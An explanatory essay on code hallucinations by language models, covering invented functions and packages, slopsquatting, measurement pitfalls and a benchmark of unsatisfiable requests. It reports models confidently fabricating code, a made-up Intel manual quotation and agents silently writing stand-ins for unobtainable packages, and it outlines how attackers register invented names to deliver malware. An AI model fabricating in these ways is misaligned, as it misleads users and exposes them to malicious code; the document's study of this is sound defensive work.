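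Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of scoring rules on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But with a one-point penalty for mistakes, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Without the safeguard, and with a penalty of 3 or 9 points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

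These were questions about facts, and the models could not look anything up. In programming, a model can check its answer instead of guessing or declining to give one. SWE-bench gives zero both to a patch that fails because it calls a missing function and to "I don't know", so a model has no reason to admit ignorance but a very good reason to look up the function before finishing. The argument about marking therefore explains an invented birthday better than it explains an invented function in a tool that could have run its code.

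### When the habit of declining fails

Models do decline some questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model when it does. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and they call these patterns features. One group of features, active by default, pushes the model towards replying that it lacks the information. When a question names somebody famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names become active and suppress that group, and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" does not have this effect, so the model declines to name his sport.

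The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model fairly consistently answered that he plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without this interference if a name is familiar but it has learned little else about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write.

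This is stronger evidence than a comparison of right and wrong answers, because the researchers changed one part of the mechanism and saw the output change. But Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The examples also concern people, not software, though something similar may well happen with code. `json` is as familiar in Python as Michael Jordan is in basketball, so a request that mentions it might suppress the default even when the model has no reliable information about the particular function. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with function names.

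### Finding errors without running the code

The Hallucination Inspector uses static analysis, which checks code without running it. Many programmers already use general tools of this kind. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tools catch models' mistakes in Python. It tested them on answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, to three sets of programming problems that require libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used library features that don't exist. Depending on the model and the problems, the tools detected 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of the nonexistent features.

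The researchers examined 600 failures by hand to estimate how much the tools could improve. They judged that static analysis could catch at most 77% of the failures in one set of problems, 70.5% in another and 48.5% in the third. Part of the difficulty is that Python, unlike Java, does not require programmers to declare the type of each object, so a checker cannot follow a chain of calls as reliably. For example, averaging one column of a table can produce a different kind of object from averaging two, and a call that works on the first may fail on the second.

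Any tool that reads only the code will miss other failures. Some depend on the data, such as when a column mixes numbers with text. Others come from the request, as when a problem asks for a function that handles a "Dataset" without saying which of two common formats it means. In two of the three sets, more than 30% of the apparent hallucinations came from unclear problems like these or from faulty tests. Miranda-Pena and colleagues counted missing functions and many mismatched types as hallucinations, so their figures cover a wider range of errors than those of Tileria and colleagues.

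They also tried to prevent the errors by blocking any token that would produce a library call not found in the documentation. In one example, the task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart that draws a line to each data point. The unrestricted model wrote a parameter that the plotting function does not accept, so its code would have stopped with an error message. The restricted model used only real parameters, but its code would have drawn a plot that still wasn't horizontal.

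### Is an invented function the least dangerous mistake?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, had made the general point a year earlier. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) argued that developers who lost confidence in a coding tool once it invented a function were worrying about the wrong thing. Running the code exposes an invented function immediately, and the programmer can fix it or give the error message back to the model. False prose has no such check, so a reader needs knowledge and patience to catch it. Willison argued that the real danger in code is a mistake that produces no error, made worse by the good variable names and convincing comments that models tend to write. Willison's remedy is to run the program and see whether it does what it should.

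A week later, the software engineer Chris Krycho replied in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. Krycho accepted the ranking but drew the opposite lesson. Krycho argued that whether a function exists is about the easiest thing to check in programming, and that a tool that gets this wrong will get subtler things wrong too, so it is sensible for a developer's confidence in it to collapse. Krycho added that Willison works well with these tools because Willison already expects every line to be faulty.

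The measurements by Miranda-Pena and colleagues support both of them. On one set of problems, 73.1% of Claude 3's programs ran but only 42.7% were correct. About 27% failed visibly, and 30% ran but gave a wrong result. When the researchers gave the faulty programs and their error messages to another model for repair, the share that ran rose by 9 percentage points, but the share that was correct rose by less than 2. Most of the gain was therefore in programs that ran but were still wrong, which is the danger Willison described. Krycho's inference also holds between models. On the same problems, Gemma 2, a much smaller model, had more programs that failed to run and far fewer that were correct. The inference is less certain within a single model, because an invented function in an obscure library may be weak evidence of how well the model handles a common one.

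Willison's "immediately" also needs some qualification. Python reports a missing function only when it reaches the line that calls it, which may be in a part of the program that rarely runs. And a program can hide the error altogether:

```python
try:
    settings = json.load_file("settings.json")
except Exception:
    settings = {}
```

Here the last two lines tell Python to continue with empty settings if anything goes wrong. A programmer might add them to handle a missing file, but they also catch the error from the missing function. The program starts normally and ignores the user's settings every time. An invented package is a worse exception, because someone may have registered malicious code under its name.

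### Tools that run their own code

Willison was already using coding agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and read the results over many steps. Agents have since become a normal way of programming with a model, and they deal with most invented functions before the user sees them. If an agent runs a program that calls `json.load_file`, Python's error message becomes part of the model's input, and the model is then far more likely to correct the name than to try it again. Agents can also search for the real function names before writing code. RepairAgent, which Pradel built with Islem Bouzenia and Premkumar Devanbu, gives a model tools for searching a project's code while it fixes bugs.

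The failure rates in the studies above come mostly from single answers by older models, so they are little evidence of how often an invented function reaches the user of a current agent. One can still get through when the agent cannot run the code. Compiling the Android patch requires Android's development kit, and testing whether the sound plays properly requires a phone or a simulated one. A call to a paid service may need a password that the agent doesn't have. A checker like the Inspector is most useful in these cases because it needs only the documentation. Tileria and colleagues suggest putting it inside the agent's loop, so that the model has to replace any nonexistent names before it finishes.

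An agent also makes the disagreement between Willison and Krycho matter more. A user who never sees an invented function loses the warning Krycho valued, while mistakes that don't cause an error remain in the code.

### Invented, outdated or misused

Kalai and colleagues, who put "hallucinate" in the title of their 2025 paper, acknowledge on its first page that such errors differ "fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Krycho goes further, calling the word "horribly misleading" in a footnote because it suggests that a model does something different when it is wrong from what it does when it is right. Anthropic's experiments mostly support this objection. The same features that wrongly suppressed the default in the question about Karpathy's papers rightly suppress it for Michael Jordan, but the model has learned the answer only in the second case.

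"Wrong call", the plainest alternative to "hallucination", doesn't convey that the function does not exist. `json.load("settings.json")` is a wrong call to a real function, and the programmer should read that function's documentation. Because `json.load_file` does not exist, it has no documentation, so the programmer has to find out which function does the job and should also doubt anything else the tool wrote about `json.load_file`. The older term, "undefined function", also covers typing mistakes. "Invented function" is better here because it conveys that the name is plausible and that nobody ever wrote the function.

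Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe `use_line_collection`, the rejected parameter in the stem plot, as imaginary, but older versions of the plotting library Matplotlib accepted it. The model had reproduced an outdated parameter, a mistake much like the one with `scipy.histogram`. A programmer who thinks of it as a hallucination may switch to another model, even though deleting one argument would stop the error.

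## Packages that do not exist

Running the code is a good way to catch an invented function, but trying to install an invented package can be dangerous. To install a package, a Python programmer types `pip install` and the package's name, and a JavaScript programmer types `npm install` and the name. The installer then downloads whatever is registered under that name. If nobody has registered it, the installer reports an error, but if a stranger has, the stranger's code can run on the programmer's computer.

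*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who asks a model for Python code to store a password safely. The model's answer imports `securehashlib`, a package that sounds plausible but does not exist. An attacker who sees this name in models' answers could register it and upload a function that scrambles passwords as expected but also sends the attacker a copy of each one. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload.

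Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. It relies on a language model supplying the wrong package name. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it. The word combines "slop", a rude term for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering a misspelling of a popular package's name to catch people who mistype it.

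### How often models invent packages

The figures most people quote come from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the tasks were questions from the website Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

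A program's `import` lines do not reliably show which packages it needs, because they name modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, programmers write `import cv2` to use an image-processing library but install it with `pip install opencv-python`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored the `import` lines. They took names from any install commands in the output, then asked the model that wrote the code which packages the code needed and which would help with the original task. They counted a name as a hallucination if it was missing from the complete lists of PyPI and npm packages as of 10 January 2024.

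The models produced 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were not on the lists. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all three of which came from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, 3.59%, and the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%.

Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so most of the package names came from the follow-up questions rather than from code a programmer would have run. This made little difference for GPT-4 Turbo, since 3.77% of the names in its Python install commands were invented.

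### The same name ten times out of ten

Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether the errors were random. They reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented package name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. In the other 18% or so, it came back in some of the runs.

Some invented names seem to be a model's standard answer to a particular prompt, while others are chance outputs that it is unlikely to repeat. This pattern looks nothing like random delirium. If every invented name had an even chance of reappearing on each run, only about one in 500 would reappear every time or not at all.

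The models' temperature settings may explain part of the pattern. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and near zero the model almost always picks the most probable one. In their main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for writing code but to 0.01 for the questions about packages. If they kept these settings for the repeated runs, the answers to the package questions would have barely changed, whether they were right or wrong. Most chatbots run at 0.7 to 1, so their users would probably see less repetition.

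Even so, randomness is not the main cause of the errors. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) removed it from eight small open models by always taking the most probable token. The average share of invented names fell only from 29.7% to 25.6%, so for most of these errors the invented name was the model's most probable answer.

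The models could often detect made-up package names. Spracklen and colleagues asked four of them whether packages were valid, using a mix of real names and names the models had made up. Three of the four identified their own made-up names more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified most packages as valid.

Repetition helps attackers, who can ask a popular model common programming questions and collect the package names it keeps inventing. It also makes asking the same model again an unreliable check, because a programmer who gets the same name three times may take that as confirmation that the package exists. Asking a different model works better, because 81% of the distinct invented names in this study were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

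### Five newer models

In April 2026, Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. In the first results, the rates ranged from 4.62% to 6.10%, and all five models had invented the same 127 names. These figures still circulate in the press. 張 (2026) repeated them in October in *幽靈依賴*.

The earlier figures are out of date. For the November 2026 version of the study, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) checked the names against the live registries, using two methods on two different days. The corrected rates of nonexistent packages run from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, and the number of shared names is 104.

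The best of the five models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. But the open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, was now in line with the commercial models, with a rate of 4.80%. Churilov concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading ones, but does not claim this for smaller ones. Djire and colleagues found rates from 16.1% to 47.9% in models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a model's size now probably matters more than whether it is open.

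The comparison with 2024 is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. Churilov took package names from install commands and `import` lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for them. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look better than they would on unseen prompts.

The 104 shared names matter most to an attacker, because a single registration could reach users of all five models. Of these, 54 differ by one character from the name of a real package. Another four are parts of the JavaScript framework Ember, such as `@ember/service`. Programmers correctly import these parts in their code but can't install them separately, because they come inside Ember's main package. Churilov suggests that tutorials often use such informal names and that all the models' developers train on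 the same tutorials. Many of the shared names therefore look more like mistakes about real software than inventions.

Churilov tested the models without search or other tools, and developers have since released stronger models, which may have lower rates. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references to papers, once a standard example of hallucination. Like a reference, a package name is a short string that either refers to something or does not. But papers and packages are different kinds of text, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. Models can still fail badly when the prompt contains a fictional package. One such name fooled 16 of the 17 models in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026).

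### What the percentages count

The stored data behind Churilov's earlier list of 127 names contained 139. Of the 35 that Churilov removed, 26 had appeared only in correct `import` statements. The models had written the equivalent of `import cv2`, which names a module, and the checker had wrongly looked for a package called `cv2`. Spracklen and colleagues had warned about this confusion between modules and packages.

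The same confusion inflated the rates. Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names, and most of the others were packages that had existed all along or strings that are not valid package names in any registry.

Python's own modules cause a similar problem. `json` comes with Python, so it doesn't appear on PyPI, and a checker that looks only at PyPI will count a correct `import json` as a hallucination. Djire and colleagues found that this mistake raised the measured rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points, from 19.0% to 28.4%.

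A made-up name is also more likely to match a real package by accident in a larger registry. Krishna and colleagues suggest this as one reason why JavaScript had the lowest average rate of made-up names in their tests. When they counted, the JavaScript registry, npm, had about 3.4 million packages, while the Rust registry had about 170,000. A model's rate could therefore fall over time without any change to the model, because people keep registering new packages.

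Researchers also divide by different things. Some report the share of package mentions that are invented, and others report the share of responses that contain at least one invented name. Suppose that two models each receive 100 requests, and that no response contains more than one invented name:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with no usable code | 0 | 30 |
| Package mentions | 80 | 40 |
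| Invented names | 3 | 2 |
| Rate per mention | 3/80 = 3.75% | 2/40 = 5% |
| Rate per response | 3/100 = 3% | 2/100 = 2% |

Model B has a higher rate of nonexistent packages per mention but a lower rate per response. The rate per response is lower partly because 30 of its responses contain no code, so they can't name a package.

Of Churilov's five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of nonexistent packages per mention, 5.02%, but the lowest rate per response, 2.15%. Churilov classed 31.51% of its responses as refusals, a category that includes empty responses and a bare "none". Excluding refusals raises its rate per response to about 3.1%, which puts it in the middle of the five. A programmer choosing a model would also want to know how often it gives a usable answer.

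### From an invented name to malware

Slopsquatting works in practice. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a package under a name that models had invented. People downloaded it, and some built it into other software. 張 reports that the researcher Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` in January 2026 because coding agents kept writing it. The name blends two real packages, `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`. 張 says 237 GitHub projects downloaded it within weeks.

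It is harder to say how often attackers do this. The best evidence comes from a mistake by Churilov, who meant to show the list of shared names privately to the registries' defenders but published it on 30 April 2026. It stayed public until 7 November. Churilov then compared the published names with others that had never been public. If attackers were watching for such lists, they should have registered more of the published names.

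Somebody had registered about 1% of both the published names (one of 104) and the unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). However, the experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of publishing the names unless it raised the rate to about 10%, and few people may have seen the list.

Of those 25 registrations, one contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. They could be attacks, names reserved by defenders, or ordinary packages whose authors happened to choose the same name.

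Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware in the past. The registries had removed the malicious code, but the models kept suggesting the names. Nobody knows whether the attackers copied the names from earlier models or thought of the same plausible names themselves.

Loupia (2026) reported in the news article *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, with names of the kind that models invent. But a plausible name is weak evidence that a model invented it, because typosquatters were choosing plausible names long before language models wrote code.

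Registration also creates a problem for the definition. If a hallucinated package is one that is missing from the registry, then recommending `securehashlib` stops counting as a hallucination once an attacker registers that name, even though the same answer is now far more dangerous. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their rates too low. To address this, Churilov compares each package's creation date with the time of the response, and Krishna and colleagues also count packages first registered after the model's training data ended.

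### Why checking the registry is not enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, does not rule out malware or the wrong package. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of models' inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The real `tabula` formats tables as plain text, has nothing to do with PDF files and was last updated in 2012. The package the user needs is `tabula-py`.

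Other researchers build the check into the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PackMonitor* that valid package names, unlike most things a model can get wrong, form a finite list. Once `pip install` appears in the output, their program blocks every token that could not lead to a name on the list. In tests on five models, the rate of invented names fell to zero, and responses took at most 28% longer.

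The guarantee covers only the name. In one of their examples, a model writes `google-protobuf`, which is not on the list, when the package it needs is `protobuf`. Suppose the list contains only `protobuf` and `google-auth`. Once the model has written `google-`, the program blocks `protobuf` as the next word, and the model can only finish with `google-auth`, a real package for a different job. The restricted code for the stem plot in the previous section failed in much the same way, using real parameters but drawing the wrong chart.

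The result also depends on who keeps the list. A copy of the whole registry includes any malware the registry has not yet removed. A hand-picked list of trusted packages is safer, but someone has to maintain it, and it will block good packages that are new or obscure.

Adding registry information to the prompt is less reliable. Djire and colleagues found that it lowered the average rate of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1% across four languages, but raised the rate for seven of the eight models in JavaScript. Retraining can do more damage. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained one model on answers without invented packages, its rate fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. A low rate on its own proves little, because a model can avoid inventing packages by recommending none.

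A better check covers the package as well as its name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) first test whether a name exists on PyPI, then use a statistical classifier to judge from the name and registry information whether the package is suspicious. Coding agents can install packages without asking anyone, so the check has to happen before the install command runs. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool by Bagmar and Saraf that blocks install commands for packages that are misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known to be vulnerable. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they tried. A person can do something similar by following the install instructions on the project's own website, which would lead to `tabula-py`.

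### A useful label for researchers

As in machine translation, researchers still investigated the errors when they called them "hallucinations". "Package hallucination" gave them a common label. It was useful mainly because readers can tell from the word "package" which list to check, so "nonexistent package" would have worked as well.

The shared label also made different measurements look alike. Krishna et al. and Djire et al. both report a "package hallucination rate" and abbreviate it the same way, but Krishna et al. measure a share of responses, while Djire et al. mainly measure a share of package names. A plainer term such as "nonexistent package rate" would be just as ambiguous.

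*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) uses a more technical term, "package-validity boundary error", for a model's failure to reliably separate real package names from plausible false ones. In one example, a model asked for weather-forecasting tools listed two real packages and two that did not exist. The term describes the fault well and suggests how to repair the model, but it doesn't help a programmer who is about to run `pip install`. The word "hallucination" also seems to be spreading. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reported that researchers who demonstrated another attack on AI assistants in July 2026 named it "HalluSquatting".

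"Hallucination" is a worse term for programmers than for other readers because it suggests a passing lapse, and many of these errors recur. "Nonexistent package" wrongly implies that a package found in the registry is safe, which is what a slopsquatter wants programmers to assume. "Invented package name" is better than either because it stays accurate after an attacker registers the name.

The word "hallucinate" doesn't suit every case. `cv2` is the correct name in `import cv2`, so a model that writes `pip install cv2` has put a real name in the wrong command rather than invented one. "Wrong package name" describes that error well enough.

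## Requests that no program can satisfy

In the studies of invented packages, the false name came from the model, but it can also come from a user who misremembered a package or copied somebody else's mistake. *Refusing the Impossible*, by Vishnu Dasu, Ashish Kundu and Gang Tan, tested models on requests that relied on nonexistent packages and on others that asked for algorithms that cannot exist. It also proposed a line between hallucinations and ordinary programming errors. Other researchers draw that line in very different places, so two published "hallucination rates" for the same model can measure mostly different faults.

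### What a perfect debugger could fix

Dasu and colleagues define a code hallucination as ungrounded code, which relies on something nonexistent, such as a made-up module, or comes with a claim that cannot be true. A code error is a defect in a program whose functions, packages and algorithms all exist. They distinguish the two by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on.

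Quicksort sorts a list by splitting it around a chosen value and then sorting the two parts. If a model's version splits the list one place too late, someone debugging it can correct the position and the program is still quicksort, so the fault is an error. But importing `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, is a hallucination, because the person debugging the program has to replace the import with something else, which changes what the program relies on.

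By this test, `json.load_file` is a hallucination, while `sum(range(1, 10))` is an error if the user wanted to include 10. `scipy.histogram` is also a hallucination, even though SciPy once had that function, because the test doesn't depend on how the model came to write the name. This makes faults easier to classify, since nobody has to guess at causes, but a programmer can't tell from the label whether a name is invented or out of date.

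Comments are harder to classify. Suppose a model writes:

```python
total = sum(range(1, 10))  # adds the numbers from 1 to 10
```

The comment is false, because the line stops at 9. But many faulty programs contain a comment or function name that describes what the code was supposed to do. If any false comment made a program a hallucination, a large share of ordinary bugs would count as hallucinations. The debugger test avoids this, because changing the 10 to 11 makes the comment true. No change to the code can make some other comments true. For example, a comment might say that a program counts exactly how many different values appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. To know whether the next value is new, the program has to keep a record of the values it has already seen, and that record grows with each new value.

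Using a real function for the wrong purpose can count as either an error or a hallucination. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, examined 6,701 API misuses by three coding models. They separated "intent misuse", such as taking an absolute value where the task needs the length of a vector, from "hallucination misuse", where the function or parameter does not exist. Dasu and colleagues call intent misuse an error if the chosen function could satisfy some reading of the request, and a hallucination if the model claims that the function does something it doesn't.

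Suppose a user asks for `names` in alphabetical order and the model writes `sorted(names)`, which returns a new list. This is correct if the user wanted a new list, so it is at worst an error. If the model also says that the line rearranges `names` itself, the code becomes a hallucination.

### The 270 requests

Most tests of coding models use solvable tasks. When a model fails one of those, the result alone doesn't show whether it invented something or made a slip. Dasu and colleagues wanted requests where any attempt to do exactly what the user asked would be ungrounded. They wrote 270, in three families:

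- Some are impossible in theory, such as the request to count different values in fixed memory.
- Others name something plausible that does not exist, such as `serde_ultra`, supposedly a package for the programming language Rust.
- The rest contain misspelled package names, packages from the wrong language, altered textbook problems, and open tasks in which the model might invent something unprompted.

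They describe all 270 as unsatisfiable, but some in the third family can be satisfied. One is to find which even-length stretch of a list has the largest sum. A program can do this, but the task is tricky because the well-known textbook solution ignores the length condition.

Each request has a one-sentence note explaining what is wrong with it. Another 91 requests serve as controls, which differ from the others by a small edit that makes the task solvable, such as replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. Without the controls, a model that refused every request would appear to perform perfectly.

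The researchers gave each of the 361 requests once to 17 models that anyone can download, ranging in size from 6.7 billion to 671 billion internal weights. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then judged the 6,137 responses with access to the notes.

### One answer about `dotenv-vault-lite`

Programmers often keep passwords and settings in a file called `.env`, outside the program. In one request, a user on a deadline wanted to load such a file with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an install command, examples, options and the sound advice never to put the `.env` file under version control. The options, such as `path` and `encoding`, belong to a real package, `dotenv`. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the requested package existed.

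Dasu and colleagues classify every hallucination along three dimensions, one of which is the kind of truth it violates. An absolute hallucination contradicts something that is true everywhere and always, such as that no method can compress every file. A relative hallucination is false now but could become true. A reference to `dotenv-vault-lite` is relative because somebody could publish a package under that name.

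Hallucinations can also be classified by where the fault appears. A syntactic hallucination is invalid code. A semantic one is valid code that installs, imports or calls something nonexistent. A factual one is code that could run but has a false claim in a comment, a name or the surrounding explanation. The answer about `dotenv-vault-lite` is semantic because the install command would fail unless an attacker had registered the name.

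The remaining dimension is how the model behaves. DeepSeek's answer was a "confident fabrication", meaning complete code with no warning. In "hedged compliance", the model outputs a warning that something may not exist, then writes the code anyway. In "task substitution", it solves a different problem without indicating the change. "Degenerate output" covers placeholders, repeated text and empty answers.

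The distinction between absolute and relative is less firm than it sounds. One of the absolute examples is a program that finds a vertex cover (a set of points in a network that touches every link) at most 1.5 times as large as the smallest one. The program presumably has to be fast, since a slow one could try every set. A fast solver for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, is one of the relative examples, because one could in principle be found. But anyone with a fast 3-SAT solver could use it to find the smallest vertex cover quickly, so the two examples belong in the same class.

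### Theorems and package names

The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to the 270 requests and refused in 31%. The study counted a response as a refusal if it said the request could not be met, even if it also offered a real alternative. The other 15% were sound answers that did not refuse, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models wrongly refused a solvable request in only one of 1,547 responses.

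Larger models did better, but by very different amounts depending on the request:

| Size of model | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion weights (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 went along with all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages. The trend for plausible but nonexistent things as a whole was also not statistically significant, though it came close (p = 0.059). Two gpt-oss models that differ mainly in size had the same overall rate of 46%. The larger one was slightly better on theory (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent things.

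A likely reason is that textbooks and papers state the theorems, so a larger model can learn more of them. No text lists the packages that nobody has published. A model cannot tell from its training alone whether a name never existed or was registered last week. It can recognise a misspelling because it has learned the correct name. The models accepted misspelled package names only 14% of the time, against 94% for correctly spelled fictional npm packages. The best answer a model can give from memory about `dotenv-vault-lite` is that it doesn't recognise the package. To find out whether the package exists, someone or some tool has to check the registry.

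The wording of the request also mattered. The models hallucinated 64% of the time when a request began "For our internal docs" and 43% of the time when it began "I'm learning" and named the language. Each request had only one of these openings, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, but the order stayed the same after the researchers controlled for the type of task.

The 94% for fictional npm packages measures a different fault from the rates of around 4% or 5% that Churilov found for invented names on ordinary prompts. In Churilov's study, the model made up the false name, while here the user typed it and the model accepted it. "Hallucination" describes the second fault especially poorly. If a customer asked a shop assistant for a product that doesn't exist and the assistant explained how to use it, people would say that the assistant was bluffing or had failed to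 check. If the error is described as "the model accepted a false package name", the user can see which part of the request to correct.

### Faults that the user would not notice

Of the hallucinations, 66% came with no warning. In another 19%, the model said that something might be wrong and then wrote the code anyway, and in 13% it solved a different task. The headline figure of 54% includes the answers with a warning, and would fall to about 44% without them. A warning greatly helps a user who reads it, but it doesn't help a coding agent that only runs the code.

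About 47% of the hallucinations would fail when the user tried to install, import or call something. Another 43% could compile and run, with the falsehood only in a comment, a name or the explanation. In one request, the user wanted to rely on a guarantee about how Intel processors write to memory. The larger gpt-oss model invented a quotation from Intel's manual to confirm the guarantee, and based its code on the quotation. Checking package names would not catch this, and a few test runs might not either.

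The 43% figure depends heavily on the choice of requests. When the task was impossible in theory, 80% of the hallucinations could run, compared with only 18% when the request involved something plausible but nonexistent. About three quarters of the hallucinations that could run came from the theoretically impossible tasks, and programmers do not often ask for algorithms that violate a theorem. The share of hallucinations that can run is probably quite different in everyday work.

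MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate, had the unusual fault of sometimes not answering. It reasons in text before it answers, and on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it used up its allowance of 16,384 tokens before giving an answer. With eight times the allowance, it still didn't answer five of the 28. The researchers classed these empty responses as degenerate output, which they count as hallucination. That is hard to reconcile with their definition, because an empty answer doesn't introduce anything that does not exist. They note that the rule adds about five percentage points to the model's rate.

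### Limits of the benchmark

Dasu and colleagues designed these requests to trap models, so 54% is a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates for an ordinary user. The same models would have had a higher rate on a benchmark with more fictional npm packages and fewer misspellings. The researchers advise reading the absolute rates as specific to this benchmark.

The AI judge seems reliable at classifying responses as hallucinations, refusals or correct answers. Its labels matched one researcher's on 94% of a sample of 138 responses. The researcher labelled them without seeing the judge's labels but then re-examined every disagreement, which may have raised the agreement somewhat. Their labels for how the model behaved matched on only 67% of the hallucinations in the sample. The finding that 66% came with no warning is therefore much less certain than the 54% figure.

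The researchers ran the 12 smaller models with compressed weights and the five larger ones without compression, so compression may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

They tested no closed models, which are available only through their makers' services and include the strongest models now available. The models they tested also answered from the prompt alone, while a coding agent could look up a package or try to install it. Even then, the agent might not stop. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, found that agents, some running on closed models, usually wrote a stand-in for a package they could not obtain.

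### Is a wrong loop bound a hallucination?

A loop that stops one step early is plainly an error under the debugger test. Under the definition in Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, it is a hallucination. They apply the word to any code from a model that looks plausible but fails to run as expected or to meet the requirements, and they treat errors as one kind of hallucination. To find the kinds, they ran programs written by 17 models and looked for failures that several models shared. They sorted these into four types:

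- Mapping hallucinations confuse types of data, or look for an item that a list does not contain.
- Naming hallucinations use undefined variables, missing properties or missing modules.
- Resource hallucinations run out of memory or go past a numerical limit or the proper end of a loop.
- Logic hallucinations give the wrong result, or consist of repetitive or meaningless code.

The definitions of these types describe what the model supposedly perceived, remembered or understood, but the method records only the code and what happened when it ran. If a program asks for the eleventh item in a list of ten, Python reports "list index out of range". Tian and colleagues call this a "structure access hallucination" and attribute it to the model misinterpreting the structure of the data. They may be right, but Python's message is more useful to someone fixing the program and doesn't depend on a guess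 about the model.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) defines hallucination even more broadly, including code with invalid syntax, so a missing bracket would count as a hallucination.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the team that built PackMonitor) tried to separate hallucinations from ordinary errors by cause in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. In their view, a model hallucinates when it fails to retain or recall information, and makes an ordinary error when it has the information but reasons badly. They illustrate this with two faulty programs for a number sequence whose value at position 1 is given in the request as 3. One program sets that value to 1, which they count as a hallucination. The other has the right starting values but tries to use a later number in the sequence before calculating it, which they count as an error.

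Nobody can tell from the finished code whether an error came from faulty recall or faulty reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore count only conflicts that are obvious without much reasoning, because they assume these usually come from faulty recall. They found 1,212 hallucinations in 3,120 programs, including useless statements that did not affect the result. They concede that faulty reasoning could explain at least one of their examples, a wrong version of a basic operation on binary digits, but consider it much less likely. A loop that stops at 9 when the request says 10 might or might not count as a hallucination under this rule.

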